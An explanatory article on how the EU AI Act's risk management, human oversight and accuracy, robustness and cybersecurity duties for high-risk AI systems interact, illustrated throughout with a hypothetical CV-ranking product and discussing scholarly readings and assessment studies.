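# How risk management, human oversight and security requirements fit together in high-risk AI regulation

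## What do the three duties require, and of whom?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a small number of practices, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, and places its heaviest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, which act as safety parts of regulated products or serve a sensitive use such as hiring. Those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 9 requires companies to find and reduce a system's risks, Article 14 requires them to build it so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 15 requires them to make it accurate, robust and secure against attack. Articles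 10 to 13 cover data, technical documentation, logs and information for users.

For example, a company might sell software that reads the CVs for a vacancy and ranks the candidates from best match to worst. An employer buys it, and a recruiter there reviews the ranking, moves some candidates up or down, and decides whom to interview. Things can go wrong without anyone intending harm. A model trained on ten years of past hiring may have picked up the prejudices of the people who did the hiring, and an applicant ranked 240th will probably never find out why.

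### What counts as high-risk

Article 6, whose current wording is in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes the product more convenient does not qualify. For some products in the annex, including machinery and aircraft, the requirements apply indirectly, through the sector's own law.

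The other way a system can count as high-risk is through its use in one of the eight areas covered by Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter applications. A company can still argue that its system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company that relies on this argument must document its reasoning and register the system, and no company can use the argument for a system that profiles people.

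CV-ranking software is unlikely to avoid high-risk classification this way. The European Commission's *Employment* examples include a nearly identical product, a tool that scores and ranks candidates from their CVs for recruiters who remain free to override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. It would exempt a tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database, and it places a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs outside the recruitment category altogether. The examples accompany the Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on which the public could comment until 23 July 2026.

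The recruiter's review does not take the product out of the high-risk class. Under the draft guidelines, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, human involvement has no effect on classification because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. The law requires oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

Most of the obligations fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Both definitions come from Article 3, which is in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking system for its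 own use is both. The Act also covers providers in other countries that sell into the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output inside the EU.

The recruiter is the overseer, the person whom the deployer assigns to watch the system and, if needed, to disregard, override or stop it. ("Overseer" is a convenient label. The Act has only the longer phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".)

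Articles 9, 14 and 15 primarily bind the provider. Most of their sentences state requirements for the system ("High-risk AI systems shall be...") without naming who is responsible, but Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets them. Deployers also have duties under Article 26, such as assigning the overseer.

How far ahead a provider must look depends on two more definitions in Article 3. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider means the system, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in sales material, instructions and technical documentation. A claim in a brochure that the system produces a finished shortlist with no human effort therefore counts, even if the manual is more careful. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.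 For example, a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon might look only at the first twenty names, even though the instructions say to sample the whole ranking.

### How a system reaches the market

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the provider does this alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have designated for such checks. For a medical device that contains AI, the assessment becomes part of the one that medical device law already requires. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies, according to recital 43 of the amending law known as the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).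 The vendor of the CV-ranking software therefore assesses its own product.

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards requested by the Commission, can make the task easier. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards for the AI Act are late. When the assessment is complete, the provider affixes the CE marking, also found on toys and phone chargers, to indicate that the system conforms to the law.

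After the sale, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system to collect and review experience from actual use, and national market surveillance authorities police products on the market. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most obligations as EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, and can also obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system. For hiring software, therefore, the first outsider with legal power to examine the provider's evidence will usually do so when the product is already in use.

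### Article 9: risk management

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It gives no formula for combining them, though engineers often multiply the two. Suppose the ranking software misreads an unusual date format in one CV out of fifty, and each time the candidate drops two places. That harm is fairly probable but slight. Suppose the software also marks down every applicant with a career break for parental leave, which perhaps one CV in a hundred shows. Those applicants lose any real chance of an interview, and most of them may be women. The parental-leave fault affects fewer people, but it is the greater risk on any sensible weighing.

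Article 9 requires a risk management system, by which the Act means a continuous process over the whole life of the AI system, with documentation and regular review. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives its four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
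2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates other risks that may arise, using the data from post-market monitoring.
4. It adopts targeted measures against the risks from step 1.

CV-ranking software poses little risk to health and safety, but it does put fundamental rights at risk, above all the right not to suffer discrimination. That makes risk assessment harder than in older product law. A lift manufacturer can count accidents, while a vendor of hiring software has to estimate how likely its product is to treat disabled applicants worse than others and how bad that would be.

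Article 9(3) limits the risk management duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If an employer wants only young staff and words its vacancies accordingly, for example, the provider may have little power to reduce the risk this creates.

The provider addresses the risks that remain within scope in an order of preference. It first eliminates or reduces them through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for those it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the parental-leave fault, the vendor would first retrain the model so that a career break no longer lowers the score. If some effect persisted, it could have the software flag the affected CVs for a recruiter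 to read in full, and it would describe the weakness in the instructions. A warning in the instructions would not be enough on its own if retraining could have removed the fault.

The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps, must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 provides no scale for judging what is acceptable, and the provider makes the first judgment about its own product.

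To support this process, providers must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. A vendor of hiring software might require, for example, that in 95 of every 100 test vacancies, equally qualified women and men reach the top twenty at nearly the same rate. If the vendor chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could hardly fail its own test. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, so a vendor of hiring software must consider applicants for apprenticeships.

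### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the other requirements. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of them into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. In CV screening, for example, the provider would build in a panel that shows which parts of a CV lowered its score, and the employer would have somebody read a sample of low-ranked CVs for every vacancy.

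Paragraph 4 lists five abilities the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must deliver the system in a form that makes them possible.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the capacities and limits of the system and monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance | Know that the software handles English CVs well and Polish ones badly; notice when every applicant from one school drops to the bottom |
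| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine tells us | Keep in mind that a high score is a prediction, and look at the CV behind it |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 92 means "above 92% of applicants" or "a 92% match with the job description" |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite the candidate in 57th place |
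| (e) Intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Pause the ranking for a vacancy and go back to reading CVs by hand |

The last of these fits a robot arm better than office software, because an arm that stops moving is usually safe. If software that ranks applicants stops halfway through a batch, some applicants have a score and others don't. The vendor therefore has to work out what a safe state would be, perhaps one in which no rejection goes out until a person has looked at the whole batch.

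The overseer must be *able* to do all five, so a provider can deliver everything in the table while the recruiter still accepts every ranking without reading it.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The usual example is a camera network that searches a crowd for known faces. A gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport photo is not covered. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception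 is wide because police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the Act, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, points out that the Act does not clearly define the three terms either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that scholars had paid little attention to robustness and cybersecurity, and identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both. Still, the article's paragraphs, available on the European Commission's *Article 15*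 page, indicate what each term covers.

Accuracy is about how often the output is right. One measure is how many of the twenty applicants that experienced recruiters would shortlist for a vacancy also appear in the software's top twenty, for example seventeen. This measure is debatable because recruiters make mistakes too. The vendor could instead compare the ranking with how well people later did in the job, but it would have no performance data for applicants whom nobody hired. Article 15 does not prescribe a measure, but the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

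Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. If one applicant sends a CV as a clean text file and another sends the same CV as a crooked two-column scan, a robust system ranks them alike, or at least reports that it cannot read the scan. The article mentions technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. For systems that go on learning after sale, providers must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible and address any that occur. For example, if the software ranks graduates of one university highly and the employer therefore interviews and hires more of them, learning from those hires reinforces the original preference.

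Cybersecurity requires the system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For example, an intruder might break into the vendor's training data and add several hundred invented "successful hires" from one college, so that its graduates rise in every later ranking. The software may then run without any error messages. A scanner that garbles CVs can do similar damage to an applicant, but that is a robustness problem rather than a cybersecurity one because nobody intended the interference.

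The intruder's method is data poisoning, the first of the AI-specific vulnerabilities in paragraph 5. The provider must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

- data poisoning, or manipulation of the training data;
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components that go into training, which matters to any vendor that builds on a model from another company;
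- adversarial examples, also called model evasion: inputs that someone has designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, for instance coaxing the ranking model into revealing details of past applicants;
- model flaws.

The last entry differs from the others because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack. The general duty of resilience in the same paragraph is broader than the list, so Article 15 can still cover an attack that the list omits.

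### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these requirements is binding yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus, which Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 or 15.

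Recitals 2 and 40 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union give the reasons for the delay. The technical standards, common specifications and guidance that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. The argument has some force for these three articles in particular, because it is hard to design for an "acceptable" residual risk or an "appropriate" level of robustness when nobody has agreed how to measure them. But the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are not ready.

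Products already on sale can remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111 (in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), the rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model once one unit has been lawfully sold. A vendor that sells its first copy of the CV-ranking software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting Articles 9, 14 and 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Few software products go unchanged for long, however, and replacing the underlying model may well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

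## How does the law connect the duties, and where do they repeat each other?

Articles 9, 14 and 15 are in the same section of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), and six clauses in that section link the three duties. A provider that ran risk management, oversight and security as separate projects would do some of the work twice. It would probably also break the law, because the clauses require it to use what it learns under one duty when carrying out the others. The clauses don't settle whether a provider's own risk assessment determines how much accuracy, security and oversight is enough.

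### The six connecting clauses

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking software tests it before sale and finds that it ranks applicants with Polish CVs about 40 places too low in a list of 400. All six clauses affect what the vendor must do about this.

Article 8(1) makes the most general connection. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, it requires high-risk systems to comply with the whole section in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the provider to take the risk management system into account in the process. The vendor therefore has to consider the finding about Polish CVs when setting an accuracy target under Article 15, because the fault would barely affect an average over all 400 CVs if only twelve were in Polish. The finding also bears on the choice of training data under Article 10 and the design of the recruiter's screen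 under Article 14. But "taken into account" is a weak phrase, and a vendor that considered the finding and had a good reason for leaving the accuracy target alone would arguably have complied.

Article 9(4) works in the opposite direction. When a provider chooses measures against a risk, it must consider how the requirements interact, so that it minimises risks more effectively and finds "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a measure against bias that also changes a system's accuracy. If the vendor stopped the software from scoring writing style, that would help the Polish applicants but might make the ranking worse for jobs that involve a lot of writing. The vendor has to consider both effects before it decides. Oversight and security measures can also interfere with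 each other.

Article 9(5) sets an order of preference for reducing risk: design first, then mitigation, then information and training. The provider must follow it until the residual risk is acceptable. Article 9(5) does not mention oversight or cybersecurity, so the provider has to work out where they belong. Protection against attack is mostly a matter of design. Oversight is part of every step. The panel that explains a low score is part of the design, a recruiter's second look at flagged CVs is a control measure, and a course on automation bias is training. Because design comes first, the vendor may not ask recruiters to correct for a fault that retraining on more Polish CVs would fix. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, adds that a provider can judge a risk acceptable only after carrying out all three steps to the required standard.

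Article 14(2) directs oversight especially at risks that persist despite the other requirements, including those in Article 9. The recruiter is therefore supposed to deal even with risks that the vendor has already identified, reduced and judged acceptable. The clause only sets this aim, and it would take evidence to show whether recruiters achieve it.

Articles 14(3) and 15(5) govern how much oversight and security a system needs. Under Article 14(3), oversight must be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, so software that sends out rejections by itself needs closer supervision than software that only sorts a list, even if both make the same mistakes. Under Article 15(5), the technical solutions for cybersecurity must likewise be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Both requirements depend on a prior assessment of the risks, which is the provider's job under Article 9.

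Only part of Article 15 ties its requirements to risk. For errors and faults, paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" and does not mention risk. Taken literally, this means the vendor must do everything it can to handle crooked scans, but need only protect against intruders as far as the risks justify. It is doubtful whether the legislators intended this difference.

### Can a risk assessment lower the other requirements?

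Suppose next that the vendor retrains the software, finds that Polish CVs now lose only two places on average, and judges the residual risk acceptable. To save money, it wants to leave out the function that lets recruiters override the ranking. On a risk-led reading of the Act, this may be lawful, because Article 9 determines how much accuracy, security and oversight a system needs, and a system with acceptable residual risk already has enough of each. On the alternative reading, Articles 14 and 15 set independent minimums that a provider must meet whatever the result of its risk assessment.

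The risk-led reading rests first on the word "appropriate" in Article 15(1). A level of accuracy has to be appropriate *to* something, and Articles 14(3) and 15(5) both name the risks. Article 8(1) makes the connection general. The testing rules also support this reading. Under Article 9(6), the provider's tests must ensure that the system complies with the whole section, and under Article 9(8) the provider defines the thresholds for those tests, so in practice the pass mark under Article 15 will come out of the provider's risk management. Schuett makes the related point that such tests help a provider interpret whether a system's current level is "sufficient" or "appropriate". The reading is also sensible, since it would make little sense to demand the same accuracy of hiring software as of software that doses insulin.

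The independent-minimums reading relies on the wording of the same clauses. Article 8(1) requires compliance with every requirement in the section, and fulfilling one, such as Article 9, does not normally excuse a failure to fulfil another. Article 9(4) refers to a balance in implementing "the measures to fulfil those requirements", so the provider may trade one measure against another as long as it still fulfils the requirements. Oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to address residual risk, so the provision would lose most of its purpose if an acceptable residual risk made oversight unnecessary. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires a check by two people however low the provider rates the risk.

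The articles' difference in scope also supports this reading. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, whereas Article 14(2) has no such limit. If Article 9 alone determined how much oversight a system needs, risks outside its scope would require no oversight.

Schuett's account of Article 9 also fits better with reading Articles 14 and 15 as independent minimums. On this account, the Act is written on the assumption that some risks will remain too high even after a provider has met all the other requirements. Article 9 serves as a backup by obliging the provider to find those risks and take additional measures. Risk management can then add to the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 but cannot reduce them.

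Schuett was analysing the Commission's proposal of 2021, and the legislators later rewrote parts of the article:

- The proposal covered all "known and foreseeable" risks. The final text covers known and *reasonably* foreseeable ones, names health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests at stake, and adds the limit to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.
- Providers no longer have to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", only as far as technically feasible.
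- The reference to the state of the art moved from Article 9 to Article 8(1), where it applies to every requirement.
- The words about minimising risks more effectively and finding an appropriate balance are new.

These changes make Article 9 narrower and more flexible than the version Schuett described. A risk outside its scope no longer triggers additional measures, so Article 9 is a weaker backup. This is another reason not to use it to lower the requirements elsewhere.

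Article 9 and the oversight duty in Article 14(2) are circular, because each deals with the risks that remain after the other has been applied. A provider can handle this by repeating the process. Suppose that in the first tests 30 of every 1,000 well-qualified applicants miss an interview because of the fault. Retraining reduces the number to 10, and in a trial recruiters who read the flagged CVs catch 6 of those, which leaves 4. If 4 is too many, the vendor returns to the design and starts again. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before deployment, and concludes that a provider must stop if it cannot bring the risk down to an acceptable level. A careful vendor would record the 10 as well as the 4, so that anyone reading the file could tell how much of the safety depends on the recruiters.

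On balance, the wording supports combining the two readings. Articles 14 and 15 require effective oversight and resilience against attack, whatever the risk assessment finds, but how much of each a system needs depends largely on its risks. The vendor would therefore breach Article 14 if it left out the override function, however accurate its ranking, but it may use its risk assessment to decide whether recruiters should read ten or forty low-ranked CVs for each vacancy.

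The minimums mean little until somebody has assessed the risks, because they rely on words like "appropriate" and "commensurate". Even the five abilities in Article 14(4) are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider that underestimates the risks will therefore set its accuracy target, security and oversight too low. For hiring software, no outside body checks the provider's estimate before sale.

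Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret these clauses with final authority, and it is unlikely to do so before they apply in December 2027. The European Commission has not yet covered them in its guidance, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with classification.

### What a provider may weigh

If the risk assessment determines how much oversight and security a system needs, the factors it may consider affect both. Article 9 sets no scale for acceptable risk, so scholars disagree on whether the assessment may consider a system's benefits.

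Schuett thinks a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, although the provider's own appetite for risk cannot settle this, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Ebers (2024), in a working paper from Stanford Law School, lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's defects and argues that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. The final text is closer to Ebers's description, since Article 9 never mentions benefits, whereas the EU's medical device law expressly requires manufacturers to weigh risks against the benefit to the patient. Such weighing can also be awkward for hiring software, because the benefit, mostly saved time, goes to the employer while the risk falls on the applicants.

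Teichmann proposes reading Article 9 in line with the safety engineering principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must then keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose the vendor could spend EUR 50,000 to cut the share of misread Polish CVs from 6% to 2%, and another EUR 2 million to cut it from 2% to 1.9%. Under ALARP it would have to pay for only the first improvement, while under a strict reading of "technically feasible" it might have to pay for both.

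ALARP gives a workable answer where the Act gives none, but it has little basis in the Act's text. Teichmann derives it from general words such as "appropriate" and "balance", and no sentence in Article 9 mentions cost. During the negotiations, the European Parliament also proposed an explicit reasonableness test for what is now Article 9(5), but the final version omits it. Still, "technically feasible" can hardly require a small company to spend millions on an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point, so authorities will probably allow for cost in some form.

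Teichmann also applies the idea to oversight, and suggests that a less consequential high-risk system, perhaps a tool that screens CVs, might need only periodic audits and an override option. Software that sorts emergency patients would need more, perhaps a person able to intervene in real time. The comparison is reasonable for a single decision but less convincing when many employers use the same product, because one fault can then repeatedly deny interviews to the same kind of applicant.

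Teichmann sets two limits on the risks a provider may accept. Residual bias that produces systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable regardless of cost, because it conflicts with a fundamental right. An acceptable risk can also become unacceptable later, because the requirements refer to the state of the art. For example, if no available software can reliably read scanned two-column CVs in 2028, the vendor may accept some errors and describe them in the instructions, but only until competitors solve the problem.

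### What kinds of obligation the articles contain

Counting the Act's requirements is another way to see how Article 9 relates to the rest. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, splits Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations and counts how many address a risk source specific to AI, such as biased training data.

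They began with the smallest numbered units of the text and divided these further wherever a sentence had its own "shall", "must" or "may". This produced 111 candidates, of which they removed 24:

- four from Article 8, which in their view only repeats that providers must meet the other articles;
- seven that permit something and do not require it;
- six addressed to the Commission or notified bodies, or concerned with the Act itself;
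- seven that merely introduce a list.

The first of these exclusions means that the count leaves out the most general connecting clause.

Four raters then sorted the remaining 87 into three classes: requirements that directly address an AI-specific risk source, requirements to set up or run a process, and requirements to produce or disclose a document. They had first practised on 21 of the requirements, revising the instructions until they agreed well enough. In the full exercise, each rater also stated a confidence level, which set the weight of their vote. One confident vote for "process" (1.00) could outweigh two hesitant votes for "AI risk" (0.33 each).

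| | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Articles 9 to 15 together | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

All 18 requirements in Article 9 concern process. The article obliges a provider to look for risks but names none specific to AI. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore call it a "meta-requirement" for the chapter and regard the risks in the other articles as the minimum that a provider must examine. From those articles they derived a list of 40 AI-specific risk sources. The list omits some familiar problems, including distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. This would happen to hiring software if most applicants began to write their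 CVs with a chatbot. Article 9 would still oblige the software's provider to deal with the problem if it is reasonably foreseeable, but the provider would find no prompt to look for it in the other articles.

Articles 14 and 15 overlap more in the work they require than in their subject. No risk source on the list comes from both articles: those such as automation bias and the lack of a stop function come from Article 14, while those such as data poisoning and feedback loops come from Article 15. A vendor therefore cannot expect to cover one article by working through the other, even where the same test or log is useful for both.

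The figures need some caution. The raters all came from the same institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering and research, so the study measures how engineers read the law. Agreement was good overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). It was lowest for AI-specific risks, the most important class, at 0.61, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 there. Sentence counts are also a poor measure of weight, since a single sentence in Article 15(5) accounts for five of the 40 risk sources. The study used the Act as first published, before the AI Omnibus altered Article 10.

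### Work that the Act requires more than once

Providers whose products also fall under certain other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, may combine the paperwork. Article 8(2) lets them build the Act's testing and documentation into procedures they already have, and Article 9(10) does the same for risk management. The Act has no similar clause for work repeated under its own articles, but providers don't need one. Article 11 requires one set of technical documentation showing compliance with the whole section, so a provider can write a single test report and refer to it under several headings. The report must still show that each article's requirements are met, and often it covers only part of what an article requires.

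| Work | Where the Act requires it | Can one piece of evidence serve both duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Articles 9(6) to 9(8): tests before sale against thresholds defined in advance. Article 15: appropriate, consistent performance and declared accuracy | Largely, but Article 15 also covers performance after sale |
| Detecting anomalies | Article 14(4)(a): the overseer can detect and address them. Article 15(4): the system withstands errors and faults | In part. An alarm record shows that the software noticed a fault, but not that the recruiter understood the alarm |
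| Halting safely | Article 14(4)(e): a person can stop the system in a safe state. Article 15(4): backup or fail-safe plans as a possible route to robustness | In part. The safe state can be the same, but the vendor must test a stop by a person and a stop after a fault |
| Logs | Article 12: automatic records that help to identify risks and to monitor the system after sale | Yes, if the log also records what the recruiter did |
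| Instructions for use | Article 13(3)(b): accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and known risks. Article 13(3)(d): oversight measures | Yes for the duty to inform. The document does not prove that the measures work |

The vendor can avoid the most repeated work in testing. If it runs 100 test vacancies and compares the software's top twenty with the choices of experienced recruiters, the result helps it choose measures under Article 9, supports the accuracy claim under Article 15 and provides the accuracy figure for the instructions. Article 9(7) also allows tests in real-world conditions. However, Article 9(8) requires testing only during development and before sale, whereas Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. The original test report will not show what happens when applicants change how they write, so the vendor also needs data from post-market monitoring,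 which Article 9(2)(c) requires it to feed back into the risk assessment.

The two duties can diverge when the software handles anomalies. Suppose it receives a garbled CV, guesses the missing dates and carries on without a message. It has coped with the error, as Article 15(4) requires, but the recruiter cannot tell that the dates are guesses. If it instead warns about every small irregularity, the recruiter will probably stop reading the warnings. One design can satisfy both articles if the software corrects trivial errors silently, flags serious ones and records both. The vendor then needs a technical test to show that the software finds the errors and a trial to show that recruiters respond to the flags.

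Article 14 requires a means of interrupting the system wherever this is appropriate and proportionate, whereas Article 15 lists fail-safe plans only as one way a provider "may" achieve robustness. The hiring vendor could use one safe state, such as a hold on all rejections, for both the interruption and the fail-safe plan. The hold would start if a recruiter pressed the stop button or if the software lost its connection while running.

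Logs are the easiest evidence to share between the duties, but also the easiest to get wrong. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events relevant to risks, to post-market monitoring and to the deployer's own monitoring. It expressly requires a record of the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. A vendor of recruitment software could therefore log every score and software fault, and plausibly claim to comply, without recording whether a recruiter ever opened a low-ranked CV or changed a candidate's ranking. Such a log would be useful for Article 15 but nearly worthless as evidence of oversight. Adding the recruiter's actions takes little work when the vendor designs the log, but much more once hundreds of employers have installed the product.

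The instructions for use cover all three duties in one document. They must state the expected levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks (Article 13(3)(b)), and describe the oversight measures (Article 13(3)(d)). Article 9(5)(c) counts providing this information as a risk management measure. A good entry would connect these items. For recruitment software, it might state that the software matches experienced recruiters on 17 of the top 20 candidates for English CVs but only 13 for Polish ones, and that a recruiter should therefore read every Polish CV in full.

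### How an assessor could check each duty

The duties also differ in the kind of evidence available. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's obligations into things an assessor can check. It groups the obligations under 11 headings, divides these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities drawn from technical standards, audit manuals and research. Each activity is either a control, which checks whether a procedure, document or safeguard exists, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

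The split between tests and controls is uneven. Under robustness and safety, which corresponds to Article 15, five of the seven activities are tests, such as subjecting the system to extreme loads, injected faults and simulated attacks. Under risk management, eight of the nine are controls, and the one test is to check continuously for anomalies after sale. Under human oversight, all seven are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time, that the organisation has defined who supervises it, and that logs record its actions.

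This partly reflects the law, since Article 9 mostly prescribes a process, and an assessor can inspect a process without measuring anything. But the mapping also has gaps of its own. None of the nine activities under risk management covers how to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable, and several concern the earlier question of whether the system is high-risk. Three of the seven activities under oversight deal with users' consent, preferences and freedom to opt out, which Article 14 does not mention. None of the seven deals with automation bias, although Article 14 mentions it. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable reference that others can extend and do not claim it is complete.

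Their lists confirm that one measure can serve several duties. Logging appears under oversight, accountability and record-keeping. The transfer of control to a human after a failure appears under robustness, although it is hard to distinguish from the manual override under oversight. In the case study, an AI system detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. When the system has low confidence in a detection, it raises an alert that a person must verify. The mapping lists this alert under robustness, but it would also be evidence for Article 14.

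Oversight could be tested, so the absence of tests is a choice. A hiring vendor could give twenty recruiters a set of rankings with known errors, such as a strong candidate in 190th place, and count how many errors they find and correct. Article 9(6) arguably already requires a test of this kind, because the provider's testing must ensure compliance with the whole section, including the rule on effective human oversight. An assessor who only confirms that the override button exists would not learn whether people can oversee the system effectively.

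## Which of the duties cover attacks and deliberate misuse?

Most of the faults in the hiring example so far, such as Polish CVs dropping 40 places, were accidents. But applicants, recruiters, employers and intruders can also interfere with a ranking on purpose, and none of the three duties covers every such case. Article 9 covers most deliberate misuse that a provider can foresee, if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15(5) covers attacks by outsiders, but its wording fits insiders badly.

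### Where each article stops

| Provision | What it covers | Where doubt begins |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Harm that affects none of these interests; misuse that nobody could expect |
| Article 15(4), robustness | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from contact with people | Events that somebody caused on purpose |
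| Article 15(5), cybersecurity | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities | People who have permission, or who are not third parties |
| Article 14, human oversight | Risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially those that persist despite the other requirements | Risks that the recruiter has no means of seeing |

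Article 9(2)(d) requires targeted measures only against the risks of intended use. Taken alone, it would let a provider evaluate the risks of misuse and then do nothing about them. Article 9(5) makes that hard to defend, because it requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2.

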